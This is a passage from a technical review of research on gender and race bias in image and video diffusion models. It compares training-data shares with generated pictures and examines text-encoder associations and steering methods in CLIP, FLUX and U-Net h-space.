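The generated pictures are the same in every row, so the fall comes entirely from a better-matched comparison. Choosing similar captions helps because job titles are ambiguous. A random caption containing "president" may refer to the head of a business association or a cricket board, whereas Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state. The captions most similar to the prompt mostly accompany pictures of world leaders, often American presidents. Seshadri and colleagues found these captions with a separate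 language model, Sentence-BERT, so that the biases of Stable Diffusion's text encoder would not affect the selection.

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 disappears between the first row and the last. The pictures are still just as skewed, but the result changes what a developer should do about the training data. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the overall share of women, T, without changing T₀, so it might have little effect on the pictures produced by prompts that say only "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting existing captions to resemble the prompts people type.

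The engineer example also simplifies the detailed results, in which women make up 20.6% of the sampled training pictures of engineers and 0% to 2.6% of the ones version 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. The amplification is therefore 18 to 21 points. Even if T₀ were 10, as in the example, 7 to 10 points would remain. Version 1.5 with the "face" prompt comes closest to the example, with 10.6% women.

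### What the matching leaves unexplained

The remaining 4.35 points are spread unevenly over the four prompts, with averages of 1.11 points for "face", 3.06 for "smiling", 4.05 for "at work" and 8.72 for "portrait photo". Only the last two differ significantly from zero. Wording can change the result for a single job even more. In version 1.4's images, women were 9% of attorneys with the "portrait photo" prompt and 65% with the "at work" prompt. They were 29% of attorneys in the training sample.

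Several things could explain the remainder. A caption can suggest a gender without using a gender word, as "muscular bearded athlete" does. The CLIP text encoder was trained on a separate, private dataset, and Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate the encoder's contribution. Guidance during sampling may also exaggerate a skew already in the data.

The averages also leave out the jobs that fit the explanation worst. Seshadri and colleagues excluded any job whose majority gender changed between the training and generated pictures, because their formula ignores the direction of a skew. The majority changed for five jobs (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor) with every prompt in both versions. Women were 65% of supervisors in the training sample but 5% to 18% of those generated by version 1.4. With three of the four prompts, the majority for surgeons changed in the other direction,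 from 30% women in the training sample to between 68% and 83% in the generated pictures. Matching captions to prompts might explain some of these reversals, but the paper does not establish what caused them.

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch between captions and prompts by using the sampled training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten pictures from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average slightly understates the problem, because many of the captions give a gender and the model followed those captions 98% of the time. Among captions that give no gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small, though significantly above zero. When prompts resemble its training captions, Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the gender split of its training pictures.

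### Other ways to compare the data with the pictures

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) is best known for Fair Diffusion, a method for correcting skewed outputs, but it begins with an audit of the training dataset LAION-5B that does not rely on captions. For each of about 150 jobs, Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to find LAION images that resembled the sentence "A photo of the face of a" followed by the job, and collected 1.83 million images in total. They also generated 250 pictures per job from the same sentence with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used the face classifier FairFace to label both sets.

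The generated pictures were further from gender parity than the training images for 56% of jobs, within four points of them for 22%, and closer to parity for 22%. Teachers were almost balanced in the data but not in the generated pictures. For aides, the skew reversed and became smaller. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the output is more biased than the data on average but find no clear tendency across individual jobs.

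Their method cannot test the caption explanation. A picture of a woman captioned "female firefighter" counts towards the training share for firefighters just as much as one captioned "firefighter", so the comparison resembles the first row of the table above. CLIP's associations may also have affected which images the search returned. If CLIP associates engineers more strongly with men, the search will return too many men and the training data will look more skewed than it is, which would hide some amplification. Friedrich and colleagues set a low similarity threshold to limit this problem. The four-point band is also narrow for samples of 250, where chance can move a share near one half by about six points. Some of the jobs in the "amplified" and "mitigated" groups may therefore belong in the middle one.

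Both studies covered only a small part of the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled everyone they could detect in an earlier LAION collection of 400 million pairs, except people too small to classify. Of the about 200 million people they labelled, in 108 million images, 42% looked male, 35% looked female, and the rest were unclear or mixed.

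They then calculated the share of women in training images whose captions contained each of thousands of words for people, including occupations and other roles such as "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they generated up to 100 usable pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line fitted to the training shares accounted for 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in version 1.1's pictures, and 63% in version 1.4's. Curved fits added one to three percentage points.

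This is strong evidence that largely the same words lean female in the training data and in the generated images. It does not mean that training data causes 60 to 70% of the skew for any particular job. A good linear fit also does not rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every word's distance from parity would fit a straight line perfectly. The analysis included captions that state a gender, so the mismatch found by Seshadri and colleagues may explain part of the remaining variation. Indirect links may explain another part, since a job title often appears beside another word associated with a gender. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

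Some researchers now avoid using training data as a baseline. *How I Met Your Bias*, a 2025 study of bias amplification in diffusion models, examines Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers but compares them only across sampler settings, citing the difference between training captions and prompts.

### Secret datasets and machine-written captions

All of this work requires the training data, which is rarely available for newer models. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *i1* that the developers of many leading downloadable models, including FLUX.1-dev and HiDream-I1, have not disclosed their training data. Outsiders cannot calculate T or T₀ for these models. They can still compare the models' pictures with the workforce, as Gupta and Brown did for Stable Diffusion, but a gap between the two could come from the dataset, the model or both.

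The i1 model is an exception because Zeng and colleagues released its weights, code and data. Other researchers could therefore repeat the caption-matching analysis on a current MM-DiT that scores close to leading models on standard benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues also found that cutting the training set from about 88 million different images to 4.4 million barely lowered quality in an early training stage. A set of that size would be much easier to label and rebalance than LAION's billions, although they did not test how rebalancing would affect gender.

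Most text-to-image models now learn at least partly from captions written by a vision-language model, a network that describes pictures in words. For i1, such a model described each image in a detailed paragraph. If these paragraphs nearly always include "a man" or "a woman", then g in the formula above approaches 1, and the image model has few captions without gender to learn from. When a prompt omits gender, the gender of the person drawn would then depend heavily on those few captions and on the text encoder.

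Machine-written captions may also mention gender selectively, as human ones do. Of four example captions in Girrbach and colleagues' paper, two describe "a woman" and two describe "a person". Four captions are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone with access to a full set could check for one. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) reported that machine-enriched captions contained more gender bias than standard ones, and that models trained on the enriched captions amplified that bias by 30.9% on average. Captioning models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of the effect may have changed too.

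Long captions also create a mismatch with short prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained models on the same images with different proportions of long and short captions, and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear correctly. With short prompts, a model trained only on short captions scored 0.47, and one trained only on long captions scored 0.17. When a language model first expanded each prompt into a paragraph, the long-caption model's score rose to 0.73, the highest in the experiment, so the finished i1 system rewrites every prompt.

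Rewriting a prompt can move the choice of gender from the image generator to the language model, though GenEval does not measure gender and Zeng and colleagues did not study it. If the language model expands "a photo of an engineer" into a paragraph about a man in a hard hat, the image generator's training data has little influence on the engineer's gender. Auditors of such a system should save the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures.

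### Training on generated images

Image generators now also learn from pictures that other generators made. In i1's first training stage, three of the 11 equally weighted datasets consist of synthetic images, including collections from FLUX and Midjourney, so about 27% of the examples are synthetic. Removing synthetic images lowered the score on one of the benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to keep them.

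Training image models on the output of earlier ones does not always strengthen existing gender stereotypes. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) generated pictures from 1,000 ordinary photo captions with Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on the results, and repeated the cycle ten times. They then generated 100 pictures for each of ten jobs and used a classifier to label gender. The people in the pictures had generally shifted towards women, even in jobs where the original model already produced mostly women. If the loop had only amplified existing skews, the mostly male jobs would have become more male.

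The pictures also became more saturated with each cycle. Hu and colleagues suspected that the model associated strong colours with women, so they repeated the experiment, reducing the pictures' saturation after every cycle. For most jobs, the gender split moved back towards its starting point. Colour therefore seems to drive much of the shift, although the classifier could also be more likely to label a person in a highly saturated picture as a woman. The experiment used one old model and only its own outputs, unlike i1's mixture of real and synthetic images, so it is a poor guide to how much the skew would change in a commercial model.

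In a related experiment without retraining, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, had one model describe a picture and another draw a new picture from the description, and repeated this several times. The people became younger, and in pictures of emotions they also became more female. The prompts concerned activities and emotions, not jobs. Still, developers who caption generated images by machine and train on the results use the same two steps. Before training, they could check for similar drift by comparing the people in the original and regenerated pictures.

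## Gender and race associations in the text encoder

The text encoder's vectors for "nurse" can be closer to descriptions of women than to descriptions of men, so some of the skew could exist before the first denoising step.

### How a job word acquires a gender lean

CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images. Training adjusts both so that a caption and its own picture get vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

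cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x · y is the sum of the products of their matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If most captions containing "nurse" accompany pictures of women, training moves the text vector for "nurse" closer to the image vectors of women.

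Girrbach and colleagues tested whether gender associations in CLIP reflect its training data, using models trained on LAION-400M, where they had labelled the people in the pictures by gender. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, they subtracted the word's average cosine similarity to pictures of men from its average similarity to pictures of women, then standardised the difference. The share of women in the training pictures for each word explained 57% to 71% of the variation in these scores, depending on the test pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis for the CLIP encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, because its training data is private.

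A few components of CLIP's image encoder contribute to its association between gender and jobs. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna et al., 2026) used CLIP to sort 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. CLIP classified 37.2% of male doctors correctly but only 13.4% of female doctors, and labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. The encoder has 384 attention heads, small units that each combine information from across the picture. The researchers identified four heads whose output aligned with words for gender, and replaced each one's output with its average over all the pictures. The share of female doctors classified correctly rose to 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points.

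The effect was much smaller across occupations. Cramér's V, which measures the association between gender and predicted job on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Applying the method to four random heads from the same layers left it unchanged, so the effect is real, but about 95% of the measured bias remained. The method had weak and inconsistent effects on age bias. Image generators usually use only CLIP's text encoder, so these heads, which are in the image encoder, do not directly affect how a generator draws a nurse.

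### Projecting a job onto a gender axis

Researchers can also measure a job's gender association from text alone, by comparing the encoder's output for a neutral prompt with its output for versions that name a gender. In a simplified example, again using the invented job of kelp grader, the encoder produces two numbers per prompt instead of several hundred.

| Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|
| "a male kelp grader" | (0.96, 0.28) |
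| "a female kelp grader" | (0.96, −0.28) |
| "a kelp grader" | (0.995, 0.10) |

Subtracting the female vector from the male one gives (0, 0.56), and dividing by its length gives the gender axis, (0, 1). Multiplying the neutral prompt's entries by those of the axis and adding the products gives its projection, 0.995 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. This is positive, so the encoder associates the job more with men.

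The neutral prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the male version and 0.927 with the female version. The difference, 0.056, equals the projection (0.10) times the distance between the two gendered prompts (0.56), as it would for any vectors of length 1. A small difference in cosines may therefore mean only that the gendered prompts are close together, and the neutral prompt could still be much nearer to one of them.

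An axis from a single job also picks up that job's quirks. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, built a shared axis from 16 jobs, using neutral, male and female prompts that describe people at work. With n, m and f for a job's neutral, male and female vectors, the steps are:

- lean of one job: b = n · m − n · f
- direction for one job: l = (m − f) / ‖m − f‖, with its sign matched to that of b
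- shared axis: g = Σ w l / ‖Σ w l‖, where w is the size of the job's lean divided by the largest lean
- gender-leaning score: s = n · g

Jobs with strong associations contribute more to the shared axis. The score for "doctor" is the projection of its neutral vector onto that axis.

### Whether small differences can produce near-total skews

An earlier paper, *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024), reports CLIP text similarities for 12 jobs, six of which appear below. The last column shows how far each job leans towards one gender, where 0% is midway between the two gendered prompts and 100% is as far along the axis as a gendered prompt such as "male firefighter" or "female nurse". These percentages are approximate and come from the paper's figures for each job's similarity to the average of its gendered versions.

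| Job | Cosine with male version | Cosine with female version | Difference | Lean on the rescaled axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 | 90% towards male |
| Chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.039 | 75% towards male |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 35% towards male |
| Teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 45% towards male |
| Hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 | 15% towards female |
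| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 | 45% towards female |

Differences as small as 0.052 and 0.022 could still explain pictures that all show one gender. "Male firefighter" and "female firefighter" have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, so even the prompt "male firefighter" would show a difference of only about 0.06. Denoisers can tell such close prompts apart, as Stable Diffusion did when it almost always followed the gender in Seshadri and colleagues' captions.

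A bigger problem for this explanation is that the leans match the pictures poorly. "Nurse" is only about halfway to "female nurse", yet the six models Vandewiele and colleagues tested drew every nurse as a woman. "Teacher" and "doctor" have the same difference in cosines, but most models in *T2IBias* drew teachers mainly as women and doctors overwhelmingly as men. Nine of the 12 jobs lean male, including librarian. Kuchlous and colleagues compared CLIP's leans with Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures for 146 professions and found only a "mild correlation".

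The paper also proves a theorem about when a biased embedding must produce biased pictures. Suppose that changing the embedding changes the denoiser's output by at most L times as much, and that denoising lasts for time T. The small differences between a run for "nurse" and a run for "female nurse" can add up, but the proof limits their combined effect:

TV ≤ √T · L · (distance between the two embeddings)

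Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities the two prompts give to any outcome. If TV is 0.05 and "female nurse" always produces women, "nurse" produces men at most 5% of the time.

Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness their theorem requires "extremely strong". A cosine of 0.973 corresponds to a distance of 0.23 between vectors of length 1. Since TV cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for nurses unless √T · L is below about 4, and the paper gives no value of L for a real generator. The theorem shows that an embedding almost identical to that of "female nurse" must produce skewed images, but not that CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is close enough to do so.

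One study's most direct evidence comes from a small diffusion model that researchers trained from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. To represent the text, they used word vectors learned from news articles, in which "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.441 with "woman" and 0.255 with "man". Women made up 59.6% of the nurses the model generated, 50.4% of the generic people and 44.6% of the philosophers.

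The training pictures were balanced, so the embedding is the likely source of any skew, but the effect is small. With 109 usable pictures of nurses, chance alone can shift the share of women by about nine points, and the result for philosophers is within the range expected from an even split. The experiment suggests that a biased embedding can skew the output, but far less than in commercial-scale models, where the nurses were all female.

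CLIP's associations can also distort how developers evaluate generators. A common metric, CLIPScore, rates a picture by the similarity between its CLIP vector and that of the prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues scored the same photographs of medical workers against two prompts. Photographs of men scored 0.02 higher than those of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A developer who picks the model with the best CLIPScore may therefore pick one that draws stereotypes. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest comparing each picture with both "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher score, which stayed roughly constant as the gender mix changed.

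### From text leans to generated videos

*FAIRT2V* concerns text-to-video models, which use similar text encoders. Zhong and colleagues scored the gender leans of 16 jobs but compared only four of them with generated videos, 100 per job, from prompts such as "A nurse is working". CEO and doctor leaned male and produced mostly men, while nurse and teacher leaned female and produced mostly women. Four jobs are too few to establish how closely the leans match the videos. "Teacher" leans the opposite way in *Bias Begets Bias*, although both papers used CLIP. A weak lean evidently depends on the wording and on how researchers construct the axis.

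In their main test, Zhong and colleagues used Open-Sora, a video model that takes text from both CLIP and T5. During early denoising, they replaced the CLIP embedding with a blend of the embeddings for male and female versions of the prompt. They measured gender skew with a divergence that is 0 for an even split and about 0.216 when everyone has the same gender. Based on human labels, the score fell from 0.216 to 0.045 for CEOs and from 0.192 to 0.023 for nurses. For CEOs, the majority gender's share fell from 100% to roughly 78%.

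This shows that CLIP's vector can control much of the outcome, but it does not show that the original lean caused the whole skew, because the formula places the blend past the midpoint, on the side of the rarer gender. If an embedding that leans towards women still gives an uneven split for CEOs, something later in the system may skew the images towards men. The paper's figures cannot confirm this because the score does not measure which gender is in the majority.

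The same limitation affects the test of T5. When Zhong and colleagues changed T5's embeddings instead of CLIP's, CEOs and doctors scored 0.122, which they describe as overcorrection. But the unmodified model averaged 0.121 for those two jobs, so the change could have reversed the skew or failed to reduce it.

### When a language model encodes the prompt

When the text encoder is a full language model, developers can add a system prompt, a hidden instruction on how to interpret the user's request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators with language-model encoders, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, to four that use CLIP or T5. The language-model group showed larger average skews across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The groups also differ in training data and design, so this comparison alone cannot show that the encoder causes the larger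 skews.

Removing the system prompt reduces the encoder's lean toward male terms. With it, neutral job prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.712 with male terms and 0.682 with female terms, a gap of 0.030. Without it, the figures were 0.705 and 0.692, a gap of 0.013. Park and colleagues report that removing the system prompt also reduces the skew in the images, though it may weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. The gender lean of a word like "nurse" is therefore not fixed in these systems, since a vendor could change it by editing an instruction that users never see.

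Park and colleagues also had the language model turn its internal representation of each prompt back into words. The resulting text often mentioned a gender the user had not specified, and it matched the pictures on demographic attributes in 64% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If the text and the pictures each showed men 80% of the time, independently, they would agree on gender in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The effect of removing the system prompt is better evidence that the text stage influences the pictures.

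### Changing the text representation

If the text encoder causes the skew, removing the gender component from its output should make the pictures more balanced. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on four versions of Stable Diffusion in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a few active features out of many, ideally with one meaning each. Other researchers have applied the technique to the denoiser, but they applied it to the second-to-last layer of CLIP's text encoder.

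Wu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 257,000 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average features of women's biographies from those of men's to get a male direction. When a prompt names one of these occupations, the method shifts the activations at the job word slightly in the opposite direction. For other jobs, it uses a weighted mixture of the stored directions.

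To test the method, the researchers generated ten pictures for each of 83 jobs and averaged the majority gender's share across jobs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that share fell only from 85.18% to 83.49%. A perfectly balanced model would score about 62%, because ten pictures rarely split into exactly five men and five women by chance, so most of the skew remained. In SDXL, the share fell by more than six percentage points, but the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, also dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the method "substantially reduces gender bias."

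The weak effect does not rule out the text encoder as a source of bias. The shift may have been too small, or other tokens in the prompt may still have carried the bias. In SDXL, a second text encoder also remained unchanged.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also tested a projection designed to make CLIP's male and female versions of a prompt alike. With it, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced men for 99.6% of the prompts that asked for women, and its images for neutral prompts were also almost all of one gender. Erasing the difference between men and women in the text therefore did not produce an even split. The denoiser may default to men when the text contains no usable gender information, or the projection may have moved the vectors to a region where the denoiser produces men.

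Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, add a gender or race component instead of removing one. They worked mainly with FLUX.1-dev, which receives a detailed sequence of vectors from T5 and a single summary vector of the whole prompt from CLIP. They changed only the CLIP summary. To build a "female" vector, they subtracted the embedding of "doctor" from that of "female doctor", did the same for nine other jobs, and averaged the differences. The new embedding is

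e_new = e_prompt + α · v

where v is the averaged difference scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. To diversify a set of pictures, the system picks a vector at random for each one.

The main test used α = 1.25 and 100 pictures for each of four jobs that were not used to build the vectors. The scores are normalised entropies, where 1 means an even split between groups and 0 means everyone is in the same group. The combined vectors specify both gender and race.

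| Job in FLUX.1-dev | Gender, unmodified | Gender, with gender vectors | Race, unmodified | Race, with combined vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

According to three visual question-answering models, the people still looked like members of their professions about as often as before. The method was less reliable in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where gender vectors raised the score for flight attendants only from 0 to 0.39, meaning about 92% were still of one gender. The method is also poorly suited to group scenes because it uses a single summary vector. Sambandham and Schön point out that adding "female" to a prompt for a team of doctors could turn the whole team into women.

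The "male" and "female" vectors are positively correlated, so gender is more complicated than a single line from male to female. Perhaps they are correlated because both add the information that the picture shows a person. The race vectors are also correlated with one another. Adding the "black" and "female" vectors gives nearly the same direction as a vector built from "black female" prompts, and similar combinations had cosine similarities above 0.87, so it is possible to steer race and gender together. Whether "lawyer" or "nurse" leans towards a race in an ordinary prompt is a separate question, and there is much less evidence on it than for gender.

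The high entropy scores are strong evidence that CLIP's summary vector can control who appears in FLUX's images, even when T5's vectors stay the same. They are weaker evidence about where the skew originates, because any vector strong enough to override the default would produce an even split, whatever the default's source. Images of nurses switched to men at about α = 1.5, while images of carpenters switched to women at about α = 0.75. The nurse default is evidently harder to override, but either the text encoder or the denoiser could cause the difference.

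Sambandham and Schön also tested the projection method that had gone badly wrong in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX, it raised the gender score for mechanics from 0.08 to 0.86, meaning the majority gender's share fell from about 99% to 72%. The score for nurses stayed at 0. They had adapted the method to newer models and to steering, so this does not test removal alone. Still, the results suggest that CLIP's gender bias matters a great deal for mechanics, while something else can sustain the skew for nurses.

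The gender lean could also come from T5, which encodes the word "nurse" too, or from the denoiser's own training. These two sources are hard to separate in newer transformers, because information from the half-finished picture also flows back into the text features. A developer who removes the gender lean from CLIP's embeddings should therefore check the pictures for each job rather than assume they will be balanced.

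## Gender information inside U-Net denoisers

Changing CLIP's embeddings balances the genders pictured for some jobs but not others, so part of the skew may arise in the denoiser. Most studies of older models look for gender information in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck.

### Measuring whether "pilot" is closer to "male pilot"

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, compared the h-space activations that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces for prompts that do and don't specify a gender. They used ChatGPT to write scene descriptions for ten jobs, such as a pilot inspecting an aircraft before departure. Each description had a male, a female and a neutral version. For each version, they recorded the bottleneck's output, a 1,280 × 8 × 8 array of 81,920 numbers.

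These numbers also depend on the denoising step and the starting noise. To reduce the effect of the step, the researchers used a latent consistency model, a variant of Stable Diffusion that predicts the finished picture in one step, and recorded only that step. To reduce the effect of the noise, they compared only prompts with the same starting noise and averaged the differences over several seeds.

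Their measure for each job is

gap = d(female, neutral) − d(male, neutral)

where d is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity. A positive gap means that the neutral prompt's activations are closer to those of the male version. CLIP then labelled pictures generated from the neutral prompts as showing a man or a woman. A follow-up by the same team, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, repeated the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and added SDXL.

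| Job | Women, version 1.5 | Gap, version 1.5 | Women, SDXL | Gap, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.33% | −0.0003 | 60.00% | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 41.67% | 0.0088 | 33.33% | 0.0172 |
| Chef | 11.67% | 0.0138 | 3.33% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25.00% | 0.0145 | 10.00% | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23.33% | 0.0153 | 10.00% | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45.00% | 0.0170 | 23.33% | 0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10.00% | 0.0295 | 6.67% | 0.0616 |
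| Engineer | 1.67% | 0.0394 | 6.67% | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 0.00% | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 1.67% | 0.0470 | 0.00% | 0.0917 |

Jobs with larger gaps mostly have fewer women. *Decoding Diffusion* calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient for this table. The rank correlation calculated from its ten rows is about −0.83 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings), and for SDXL it is −0.78. The table contains no job that the models draw almost entirely as women, so it can't show whether "nurse" would have a large negative gap.

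"Doctor" is the clearest exception in version 1.5. Its gap is slightly larger than those for lawyers and farmers, but 45% of the doctors were women, compared with 25% of the lawyers and 23% of the farmers. Without doctors, the rank correlation would be −0.93. The percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 pictures per job. With that many pictures, chance can move each share by 11 to 13 points, so it could explain a 20-point difference but probably doesn't.

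The prompts may explain some of it, because several of the doctor descriptions include a second person, such as a nurse, a patient or a child. CLIP labelled each whole picture as either "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman", so a female nurse beside a male doctor could have changed the label. The gap could also be misleading, because *SCALEX* notes that adding "female" to a prompt may also change the age, style or background, and the cosine distance includes all of these changes. In SDXL, doctors fit the pattern better and chefs become the exception. The gap for chefs is close to that for scientists, but only a tenth as many of them are women.

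*SCALEX* also tests whether the gaps depend on how the prompt expresses gender. In version 1.5, gaps measured with "man" and "woman" correlated at 0.92 with those measured with "male" and "female", 0.84 with pronouns, 0.85 with first names and 0.72 with titles such as "Ms." In SDXL, the correlation was higher for pronouns, at least 0.96, but fell to 0.62 for first names and 0.50 for titles. A name also suggests an age and a culture, so a weaker match is unsurprising. Four of the 100 prompts meant to be neutral contain "his" or "her", which affects the results for teachers, lawyers and scientists.

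Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL has the stronger gender bias, partly because the distances inside its network are larger. The pictures are better evidence, since they can be compared directly and distances inside two different networks can't. Across the ten jobs, women's share of the pictures averaged 22% in version 1.5 and 15% in SDXL. Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace instead of CLIP, also found more men in SDXL's pictures. The table doesn't include nurses or social workers, so the new figures don't help settle the disputed results for those jobs.

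A gap in h-space could originate in the text encoder or in the denoiser. The U-Net's earlier layers receive the prompt's embeddings through cross-attention, so a male lean in CLIP's vector for "pilot" could reach the bottleneck even if the denoiser added nothing. One way to separate the two sources would be to measure the gap again with an embedding that has no measurable gender lean, but neither paper does this.

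The h-space vectors also mix gender with other features. Zeng and colleagues compared neutral descriptions of people's hair with "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". The description of a bald head with a groomed beard had a gap of 0.20 towards "man", while the one of soft, shoulder-length curls had a gap of 0.21 towards "woman". They also turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women by subtracting the vector for a man's portrait and adding the one for a woman's, but these few examples don't show how often the method works.

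### Adding a learned "female" vector

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how often such edits succeed. They learned a vector for "female" from Stable Diffusion 1.4's own pictures, with no human labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 1,000 pictures from "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to them and ask the same model to predict the noise, using the prompt "a photo of a person".
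3. Add an adjustable vector c to the model's h-space activations while it makes the prediction.
4. Change c, and nothing else in the model, to make the predictions more accurate.

The prompt in step 2 no longer mentions that the person is a woman, although the pictures all show women. The vector can reduce the error by supplying the missing information. In symbols, the method looks for the c that minimises

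‖n − n̂(zₜ, t, "a photo of a person", c)‖²

averaged over pictures and denoising steps, where n is the noise added to a picture and n̂ is the model's prediction. Li and colleagues learned a "male" vector in the same way. During generation, they picked one of the two at random for each picture and added it to h-space at every step.

They tested 36 jobs with 150 pictures each and labelled the people with CLIP. Their score for two genders is the distance from an even split divided by 0.5, so a score of 0.92 means that 96% of the people have the same gender. Converted into percentages, some of the results are:

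| Job | Majority gender's share, unmodified | With a random "male" or "female" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 96% | 50% |
| Mechanic | 100% | 57% |
| Nurse | 100% | 81% |
| Receptionist | 92% | 82% |
| Hairdresser | 96% | 86% |
| Construction worker | 100% | 90% |

Averaged over all 36 jobs, the majority gender's share fell from 84% to about 59%. The vectors came from pictures of a "person", yet they produced an even gender split for doctors and a nearly even one for mechanics, so a gender direction in h-space is not tied to one job. But a vector of fixed strength has much less effect on other jobs. If every nurse picture given the "female" vector showed a woman, the "male" vector produced a man in only 38% of the nurse pictures where it was used (19 out of 50). By the same reasoning, the "female" vector produced a woman in 20% of the construction worker pictures where it was used.

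The prompt's wording also affects the gender balance. When Li and colleagues added "successful" before the job, doctors stayed evenly split, but the majority gender's share of carpenters rose from 54% to 83%. The vectors had not changed, so the longer prompt evidently had a stronger gender bias. The bias in "successful carpenter", "nurse" and "construction worker" can outweigh the added vector, but the experiment does not show whether it comes from the text encoder or the denoiser's weights.

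In *Latent Directions*, López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024) shifted the gender of doctors by working in a different latent space. They took partly denoised latents from 50 pictures of men and 50 of women, found the direction that best separated the two groups, and added it to SDXL's starting noise. In 100 pictures, women's share of doctors rose from 0% to 52%. As with the CLIP vectors added in FLUX, being able to change the pictures this way doesn't show where the skew arose.

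Starting noise depends only on the random seed, so it cannot contain a learned link between doctors and men. Altering it still changed the perceived gender of about half the doctors. The noise direction had much less effect for other jobs, shifting the result by only eight percentage points for firefighters and three for engineers. López Olmos and colleagues expect better settings to improve these results.

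### Finding individual features with DiffLens

A vector for "female" changes many activations at once and may also change the smile, the background or the person's age. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLens, a three-stage method intended to find a small set of features that matter for gender and change only those.

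The first stage is a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of network that Wu and colleagues applied to CLIP's text encoder, trained here on h-space activations. It converts an activation vector h into a longer vector s, then back again:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the largest k entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h. For Stable Diffusion, s has 5,120 entries, or features, and the autoencoder learned from 100,000 generated face photos of people in various occupations.

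The second stage finds the features related to gender. Shi and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict perceived gender from h-space, then calculate how much each feature contributes to its prediction. The attribution score of feature i is

S = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × average slope of F with respect to sᵢ

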